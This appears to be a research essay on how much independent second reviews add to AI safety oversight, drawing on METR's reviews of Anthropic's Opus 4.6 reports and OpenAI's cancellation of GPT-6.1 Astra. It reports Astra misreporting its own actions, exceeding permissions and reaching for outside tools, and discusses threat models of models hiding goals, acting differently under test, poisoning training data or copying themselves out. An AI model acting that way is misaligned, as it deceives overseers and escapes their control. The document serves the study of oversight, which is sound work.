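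A reviewer can also have limited binding powers, such as a right to demand evidence or to delay a release until the developer answers an objection in writing. Either power would make objections harder to ignore, and a false alarm would not amount to a ban. The developer would still have some reason to be less open, though not as much as under a full veto.

Developers have similar internal arrangements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approving a release, running further tests or strengthening protections.

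The framework also commits OpenAI not to release models with certain dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI wrote that rule and can change it. The Decoder reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk does not increase. Outside commitments do not yet provide a stronger check, because the White House accord has no penalties for a developer that ignores its auditor.

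### What changed after METR's reviews of Opus 4.6

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 were advisory, and both came after the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was already public on February 6. Anthropic had planned to publish the sabotage report shortly after the launch and show the redacted passages to outside reviewers later. METR began its official review on February 11, so its findings could not have changed the decision to release the model.

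METR's objections changed the report. Anthropic received METR's draft review on February 25 and returned a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two significant objections. The first was that Anthropic had mainly considered dangerous goals that arise from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although such goals could also come from earlier stages of training. The second was that the report should have stated more clearly, preferably in testable form, which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

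Most of the objections that METR removed concerned the reasoning or explanation in the report. The most serious ones that remained called for new measurements of how much the model's behaviour changed when it recognised a test, and how well the model could hide its reasoning after training designed to bring out that ability. Three weeks is enough time to rewrite an argument but may be too short for experiments like these. The model was already on sale, so Anthropic had no release date to delay while it ran them.

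METR also made recommendations that could reduce the risk from later models. For example, it advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all Claude Code use, up from 10 per cent. If Anthropic did so because of the review, the benefit would count towards the review's value even though the verdict on Opus 4.6 stayed the same.

The second review began on March 6 and covered the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published them on May 8 and recommended that readers use the first.

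Anthropic based its argument mainly on its survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. METR found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 49 per cent would have given the same answer. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was a main input into deciding whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

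The second review also corrected the first, which had said that all five employees with worrying answers later changed them. Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had treated Anthropic's description of the survey as a minor issue in March, but now rated the miscount as significant. Because METR expected Anthropic to correct the description, it dropped that objection and a minor one from the updated version.

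That correction would make the report more accurate, but it would not make the survey stronger evidence. METR still found the report's conclusion inadequately supported, and accepted it only because of outside evidence such as months of public use. METR wrote that without such evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers were not reassuring enough.

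If METR had reviewed the R&D argument before the release and had a veto, it might have blocked Opus 4.6. Later evidence suggests the block would have been a false alarm, at least about automated R&D. A right to demand better evidence would have worked better than a veto, because Anthropic could have run a larger survey with finer-grained answers before the launch. After the launch, Anthropic could instead wait for the public to supply the missing evidence.

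### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model deceived people more than its predecessor, sometimes by misreporting what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

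The testers worked for the developer, so they lacked METR's formal independence. But they had results before the release, and they worked for the people who could stop it. Their findings changed the decision, which METR's more detailed criticism of Opus 4.6 could not do.

This is only weak evidence that internal reviewers are good at stopping unsafe releases. Outsiders hear about models that a company shelves, but usually not about warnings that its leaders overruled. The reported problems were also fairly visible in tests. A company might respond differently to a doubtful argument about hidden goals, especially if its product were as far along as Astra.

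OpenAI could also have asked a second reviewer whether its tests had raised a false alarm. In the running example, the first reviewer flags 170 systems, 80 of them faulty. If an independent second reviewer passes one of the flagged systems, the chance that it is faulty falls from 47 to 16.5 per cent. The table shows the value of the second opinion per system reviewed.

| Cost of holding back a sound system | After the first reviewer passes the system | After the first reviewer flags it |
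|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 2.5 |

When a developer loses little by waiting, it should hold back a flagged system even if a second reviewer passes it, so the second review can't change the decision. When delay would hurt the developer more, a pass from the second reviewer can justify release. A company in a hurry therefore has more reason to seek a second opinion on bad test results than on good ones. The public bears more of the harm from an unsafe system, so it would often prefer that companies put more effort into rechecking good results than bad ones.

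Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Another company with the same results might have released the model. The strongest argument for Jackson's view is that OpenAI weighs the cost of delay against its own losses, which may differ from the public's. To do better, though, an outside decision-maker would need OpenAI's test results before the planned release.

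### Review before action and afterwards

A review before release can prevent all the harm from a fault, but the reviewer has little time and must rely mostly on tests. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. After release, a reviewer can study what the model does for real users, but some of the harm may already have happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

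Whether a review before or after release prevents more harm depends on how quickly the harm builds up. Suppose a two-week review before release would find 10 of the 20 faulty systems that the first reviewer passed, while a review 13 weeks after release would find 16. The table compares how much harm each review prevents when each fault causes harm of 100. It leaves out false alarms.

| When the harm occurs | Prevented by the early review | Prevented by the later review |
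|---|---|---|
| Evenly over a year | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Evenly over six months | 1,000 | 800 |
| Within the first week | 1,000 | 0 |

The later reviewer does better only if the harm is gradual and lasts for more than about 35 weeks. A developer that replaces models every few months may have retired a faulty model before then.

Real use is also better evidence about some faults than others. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate a field of research, some of its many users would probably have noticed and reported it. Users are much less likely to notice a model that hides a bad goal and waits for a chance to act on it. The uneventful months after release therefore support METR's conclusion about R&D more strongly than its conclusion about sabotage.

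Some actions can't be undone. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove flaws it has already hidden in other software, or repair a later model trained on data it poisoned. In these cases, an accurate review after the event can still help people limit the damage, but it can't replace an earlier one.

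Damage can also start well before a model's public release. Anthropic's sabotage report covers eight ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Six could begin inside the company, including weakening safety research, poisoning training data and running copies of the model without permission. The other two involve sabotage inside other AI developers and governments. If staff have used a model for months before its release, a reviewer who arrives just before launch is too late to prevent most of the eight.

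Developers have begun to move some checks earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates the safeguards for research, staff use and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the decision on Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

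An earlier review has its own weakness, because the model is still changing and a reviewer who approves a training run must judge what it might become. OpenAI calls full safety cases for training an aspiration and acknowledges that AI's unpredictable new abilities make it hard to match the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power. Early approval should therefore allow training to continue but not count as approval for release.

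### How quickly a verdict goes out of date

Outside reviews of leading models have usually appeared weeks or months after the situation they describe. Each delay in the table runs from the date by which the model was public or, for the broader assessments, from the last date the assessment covered.

| Assessment | Counting from | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (2026) on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | February 6 | March 12 | 34 days |
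| METR on automated R&D in the February risk report | February 6 | May 8 | 91 days |
| METR on rogue deployments at four companies | March 16 | May | About two months |
| Anthropic's August risk report | July 15 | August 14 | 30 days |
| METR on misalignment in the August report | July 15 | October 20 | 97 days |
| METR on automated R&D in the August report | July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |

thezvi remarks that a one-month gap before the August report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's reviews of that report took more than three times as long to appear.

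Publication dates overstate how long the developer had to wait. Anthropic had METR's draft on the sabotage report 19 days after February 6, and METR's list of disagreements about R&D after 47 days. METR's November review also used newer evidence than the report it assessed. But customers, officials and other developers had to wait for publication. Reviewers who work inside a company can shorten the developer's wait by raising a problem as soon as they see it. OpenAI has agreed on publication and disclosure periods with its embedded assessors, so the public may still learn of a finding later than the company.

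By the time METR published its R&D review in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR stated that neither Anthropic's argument nor its own review applied to that model. A reader who saw only METR's agreement that the risk was "very low" could easily have thought it covered the new model.

Risk ratings can also change because people learn more about the past. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings in August, for misalignment in high-stakes settings and for known chemical and biological weapons. The weapons rating rose after Anthropic discovered the 11-month gap in its filters. A review that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong when it was published, even if the model never changed.

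Frequent updates make it harder to know when a new review is due. OpenAI says advances in reasoning allow it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A small update may not seem to justify another month of outside work, but several together can produce a model that no reviewer has examined. Automated tests can check each update quickly, but they will keep missing problems they weren't designed to detect.

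A conclusion is safer to reuse if it comes with the conditions under which it would no longer apply. Anthropic's sabotage report listed assumptions that had to hold for its conclusion to cover similar future models. METR mostly agreed with extending the conclusion this way, but wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. Anthropic's 2025 report had included this assumption, and the March revision still left it out. Without it, readers would not know that a large contract with another AI company should reopen the question of sabotage at that company.

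### Staged release

Developers can combine early and late review by giving a model to a small group first and deciding later whether to extend access. When a verdict is doubtful, this also loses them less than cancelling the release. In the example where holding back a sound system means a loss of 25, the second reviewer's objection had no value because the developer would release a flagged system anyway. Suppose the developer could instead release the flagged system to 5 per cent of users for a trial period. The trial means a loss of 5 for each sound system, and it exposes 60 per cent of faults after they have done 5 per cent of their harm.

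Of the 97 flagged systems, 16 are faulty. Releasing all 97 in full would cost 1,600, and holding them all back would cost 2,025. The trial would catch 9.6 of the faulty systems on average, at a cost of 48, and miss 6.4, at a cost of 640. Trials of the 81 sound systems would add 405, for a total of 1,093. The second reviewer now saves 507 compared with releasing them all, or 0.61 for each of the 830 systems it examined. Without the second review, putting every system through a trial would cost 4,910, compared with 2,000 for releasing every system, so the trial is worthwhile only for the systems the reviewer has flagged.

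The saving depends on the developer being willing to stop. If it has already promised the model to customers, it may respond to a bad trial with only minor repairs. The verdict would be harder to ignore if the developer decided in advance which results would end the trial and let someone outside the product team apply that rule.

The calculation also assumes that a small release causes a small share of the harm. That assumption is reasonable for bad advice, which does less damage when fewer people receive it. It fails for a model that could copy itself to outside servers or poison its successor's training data, because a single user or employee might give it enough access to do so. A developer worried about those faults would need the second review before anyone, including its own staff, used the model for real work.

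## How to measure whether a second reviewer adds anything

A developer can measure what a second reviewer adds by giving both reviewers the same cases, some with known faults, and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one finds. Other measures are easier to report, such as how often the reviewers agree, how accurate the second one is, or how many extra problems it raised, but all of these can look good even when the second reviewer adds little.

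### Figures that mislead

High agreement between two reviewers can mean that both are good or that they have the same blind spots. The second reviewer's catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who objects to almost everything catches almost every fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on the correct and faulty versions of 114 hardware designs, shown one version at a time. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8 per cent of the faulty versions, about half as many as Claude Haiku 5.5, but it also rejected 59 per cent of the correct versions, compared with 2 per cent for Haiku.

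Counting extra findings is misleading because any second reviewer who differs at all from the first will add some. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one model's review found 56 of 150 known errors, another model's found 64, and together they found 85. If the review that found 56 came first, the other added 29, or 31 per cent of the errors the first had missed, although it found 43 per cent of all errors. If the two reviews had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together. Using a second model was still better than repeating the review with the same one, since two reviews by the same model found only 64 errors between them.

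A second review can also add false findings. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second round of AI review added an average of 0.37 correct findings and 3.24 false ones per item, about nine false findings for each correct one.

Even when a second reviewer's findings are correct, they may not change the system's overall results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an AI system that checked clinical notes for missing facts, then rechecked each fact it had flagged as missing. The recheck reversed 79 of 299 flags and accounted for 32 per cent of the system's running cost per note. Yet it made no measurable difference to how often the system detected omissions in the faulty notes, which was 18.3 per cent with the recheck and 17.6 per cent without it.

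### A paired study

A paired study avoids these problems by following both reviewers through the same cases.

1. Choose cases like those in the real review, such as transcripts of a model at work, sections of safety reports, or small models trained for the purpose. Include sound cases to measure false alarms.
2. Before the reviews start, write down the types of fault and how large a gain would justify the second reviewer.
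3. Record each reviewer's findings before either sees the other's.
4. Compare the findings with a reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of which faults are really there.
5. For each type of fault, count those that both reviewers found, only the first found, only the second found, and neither found.
6. Show the confirmed findings to the person who makes the decision, without naming the reviewer, and ask which would change it.
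7. Have the first reviewer, or a fresh copy of it, repeat the work, to see whether a different reviewer adds more than a second attempt.

Blind recording matters for AI reviewers as well as human ones. Amoei and colleagues cite a medical trial in which a language model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3 per cent when it answered first.

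A reviewer should get credit only for identifying the actual fault. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 per cent of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41 per cent. A developer who trusted its mistaken explanations would have looked for the wrong problem.

The reference standard can be wrong too. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 designs labelled faulty worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all apparent misses.

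To estimate how many faults both reviewers missed, someone also has to check a random sample of the cases that everyone passed. For *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software failures, two people read 600 records that an initial filter had excluded and found four that belonged in the study. That implied about 45 wrongly excluded records in total, with a 95 per cent interval from 14 to 111.

The repeat in step 7 can be hard to beat. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a five-stage AI review found 44.9 per cent of the planted defects and took five times as long as one simple review. Three simple reviews together found 54.4 per cent, though they left a reader with about 69 findings to sort through, compared with about 21.

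### A worked example

Suppose a paired study has 200 cases, 100 of which have one fault each. The intervals in the table show which true rates are reasonably consistent with the results from so few cases.

| Type of fault | Both found | Only first found | Only second found | Neither found | Conditional catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour by the model | 24 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 50% (30–70%) |
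| Errors in the safety report | 30 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 17% (5–45%) |
| All | 54 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 38% (23–55%) |

The first reviewer found 68 faults and missed 32. The second found 66, but only 12 of them were faults the first had missed. Most of those 12 were faults in behaviour.

On the 100 sound cases, the first reviewer raised 8 false alarms and the second raised 11, with 4 in common. The second reviewer therefore added 7 false alarms along with its 12 true findings. If the second review costs $41,000 and checking each of the 19 new reports costs $1,000, the total is $60,000, or $5,000 per added true finding. If 5 of the 12 true findings would change a decision, the cost is $12,000 per changed decision.

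These costs depend on how common faults are. If one case in 100 had a fault, rather than half, the same reviewer would cost about $230,000 per added true finding.

The intervals are wide because the conditional catch rate depends only on faults that the first reviewer missed. Narrowing the overall interval to about 10 percentage points either side would take around 90 such misses, which means about 280 faulty cases. Showing that errors barely overlap takes far more cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a pair with independent errors would pass their proposed overlap test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

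*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so a new model may need a new study.

### Planted faults

A developer who plants faults knows where they all are, and so can count even those that both reviewers miss. But planted faults are hard to make realistic. Mahmud compared real and artificial bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. Most of the real bugs were mistakes by AI code generators. The 12 models tested missed the real bug in 28 of 504 attempts, but missed only 9 of 504 when the bug was artificial and consisted of a single altered operation. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they are in plausible-looking code written by a model, whereas an artificial change stands out.

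In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a combined score for finding bugs and avoiding false alarms fell by 92 per cent when AI reviewers were tested only on real bugs. The artificial bugs were small, familiar and unambiguous, whereas finding some of the real ones required information missing from the code under review.

Easy faults raise both reviewers' scores and can hide the difference between them. If the first reviewer finds 98 of 100 planted faults, only two are left for the second reviewer to add, which is too few to measure its contribution.

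An attempt to plant a fault may also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

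How a fault is planted also affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found behaviours easier to uncover when models had learned them from artificial documents than from demonstrations. A study should therefore plant faults in several ways and include real ones where possible. For example, a developer could give reviewers the records that existed just before it discovered an old incident. The reviewers must not already know about the incident, which is hard to guarantee for an AI model whose training data may have described it.

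### Eight files and 24 reviews

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) is a cautionary example of how a small study can seem to prove that a second look works. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had AI reviewers examine each file three times under each of four arrangements, for 24 reviews per arrangement. Reviewers found the planted defect in 14 of the single-pass reviews. With a second pass, they found it in 18 reviews if they saw each other's lists and in 22 if they did not. An outside tool found it 9 times.

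The 24 reviews were not independent, because a defect that was easy to find once was usually easy to find again. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and arrangement, the three reviews either all succeeded or all failed. The difference between 22 and 14 has a p-value of 0.017 only if the reviews are treated as independent.

Kwon therefore repeated the calculation with the file as the unit. The two-pass arrangement did better on five files and equally well on the other three. If the arrangements were really equal, all five differences would point the same way with probability

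2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25 per cent

This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The other apparently significant result, 18 against the outside tool's 9, rose from p = 0.019 to p = 0.109.

Kwon concludes that eight files were too few to tell whether a second pass helps. Kwon calculates that a study would need 12 to 25 files to have a good chance of detecting a real difference, depending on the size of the difference. Reviewing the same eight files more times would not help. Similarly, in a study of AI systems, hundreds of transcripts from three models may count as little more than three cases.

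Another weakness of the comparison was that first-pass results varied even when the prompts were identical. In two of the arrangements, the same first-pass prompt found the defect 15 and 20 times. The second pass then added only three and two detections, all in one file, and lost none. It therefore accounted for two of the eight detections separating 22 from 14, and the other six came from a better first pass. Comparing the two passes within one run, as a paired study does, removes the error caused by variation between first passes.

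Kwon also checked the AI model that had scored the reviewers' claims by having another model judge 40 of them. The two models agreed every time. Kwon warns that the true disagreement rate could still be about 7 per cent, since at that rate the models would agree on all 40 claims about once in 20 attempts.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

In a real review nobody knows the total number of faults, but the overlap between two reviewers gives an estimate. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second has found half of the first reviewer's 20. If it finds half of all faults, its 15 findings imply a total of

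20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers have found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

Biologists developed the *capture-recapture* method to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals in a later catch. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its use in software inspection to 1992. Software teams use it to help decide whether a document needs another inspection.

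The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to find the same faults. Suppose there are 40 faults, and one reviewer finds 20 while the other finds 15. If they were independent, they would have 7.5 in common on average. If they have 10 in common because some faults are easy for both to find, the formula gives a total of 30. They have found 25 between them, so the formula implies that 5 remain, when there are actually 15. An error correlation of only 0.26 produces this error, about the same as Zubeldia and colleagues measured between two leading AI reviewers of scientific papers. Faults that neither reviewer could find don't affect the estimate.

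*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, tested estimates of the number of defects using NASA professionals' inspections of documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions had a typical error of 5 to 16 per cent. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, by El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), found in simulations that a version allowing for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Even a rough estimate from two reviewers can therefore justify another review, but a low one is a poor reason to stop because the estimates tend to be too low.

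A shared failure can badly distort the result. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, including those missing from every log. When the estimate relied on two logs that lost data in the same outages, its 95 per cent interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, raised this to 269. The faulty estimates contained no sign that they were wrong, so a developer has to examine how the reviewers work to find shared causes of error.

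The estimate can also be too high when reviewers specialise in different faults, so it is safer to estimate each type of fault separately. False alarms also inflate the estimate because they add to one reviewer's list but rarely to the overlap. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) show in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* that if one list is complete and correct and only 82 per cent of the other is genuine, the estimate is 1/0.82, or 1.22, times the true total. Reviewers should therefore confirm their findings before counting the overlap.

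### Judgements without an answer key

Nobody can check directly whether the risk of catastrophe from a model was really "very low", but reviewers can record forecasts that later events will test. Before they compare notes, each reviewer should write down a probability for the main risk and for several less serious events that would bear on the same reasoning, such as the developer disclosing unauthorised access by its model within six months. Each should also give reasons and say what evidence would change the estimate.

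A third party should hold the dated copy of the predictions and scoring rules, as in a staged blind review. Kwon sealed several sets of predictions and rules in advance, but resealed one set of scoring rules for the last time four minutes after scoring had begun. The earlier versions are lost, so Kwon can't show that those rules came before the results. Theodoro published seven predictions before the main runs, and six came true. The seventh, that the main estimate would miss its accuracy target, was wrong under the rules set in advance.

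Once the reviewers compare notes, they should log each consideration that one of them had missed, how far it moved the other's estimate, and whether it later held up. METR's question about the training pressure on Claude's written reasoning would count as useful because it led Anthropic to correct its report. METR withdrew its objection about Claude Opus 4.6's refusals after hearing Anthropic's explanation, so that objection would not count. The reviewers should update the log as they learn more, because a consideration can change a conclusion and still be wrong.

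Later events can then show whether the second review improved a reader's forecasts. Suppose a reader gives an incident a 10 per cent chance after the first review and 30 per cent after the second. The change in the logarithmic score is

if the incident happens: log₂(0.30/0.10) = +1.58 bits

if it does not: log₂(0.70/0.90) = −0.36 bits

A positive average over many forecasts means the second review brought the reader closer to the truth. One year without a catastrophe is very little evidence of whether the review improved the reader's forecast of catastrophe. If the review had raised that forecast from 1 to 3 per cent, its score would fall by only 0.03 bits, so forecasts of less serious events are needed as well.

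These scores have their own biases. Several incidents with one cause should count as a single case, for the same reason that Kwon counted files. Undiscovered incidents make the more reassuring reviewer look right. If a developer fixes a fault because of a warning, the incident may never happen, which would make a useful warning look like a false alarm. Reviewers can reduce this last problem by forecasting what will happen if the developer releases the system unchanged, and scoring only the cases where the developer does so.

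### When to add, replace or spend elsewhere

A developer can use the results of a paired study to answer the following questions in order, separately for each type of fault.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is it too late for any finding to change the decision? | Hold the review earlier next time, or save the money |
| Did both reviewers miss faults because they lacked the evidence? | Pay for better access |
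| Did they have enough access, but no test that would expose the fault? | Pay for a different test |
| Does the second reviewer find few of the first's misses, or no more than a repeat by the first would? | Look for a second reviewer who works differently |
| Does the first reviewer find almost nothing that the second misses? | Replace the first with the second |
| Does each find many of the other's misses at an acceptable cost? | Keep both |

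Expanding a reviewer's access comes before adding another reviewer because access can make a much larger difference. The AI reviewer that Lijo tested on financial briefs caught 48 per cent of planted errors when it could look up three lines of the company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. Adding a second reviewer that was also limited to three lines, and missed errors independently of the first, would have raised the total only to 73 per cent.

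In the worked example, both reviewers are worth keeping for faults in the model's behaviour. The second found half of the faults that the first missed, and the first found 6 of the 16 that the second missed. For errors in the safety report, the second reviewer found only 2 of the 12 that the first missed, so the developer could use the first alone while it looks for someone who reads the report differently. Before paying either reviewer, the developer should find out why both missed the same 20 faults and errors.
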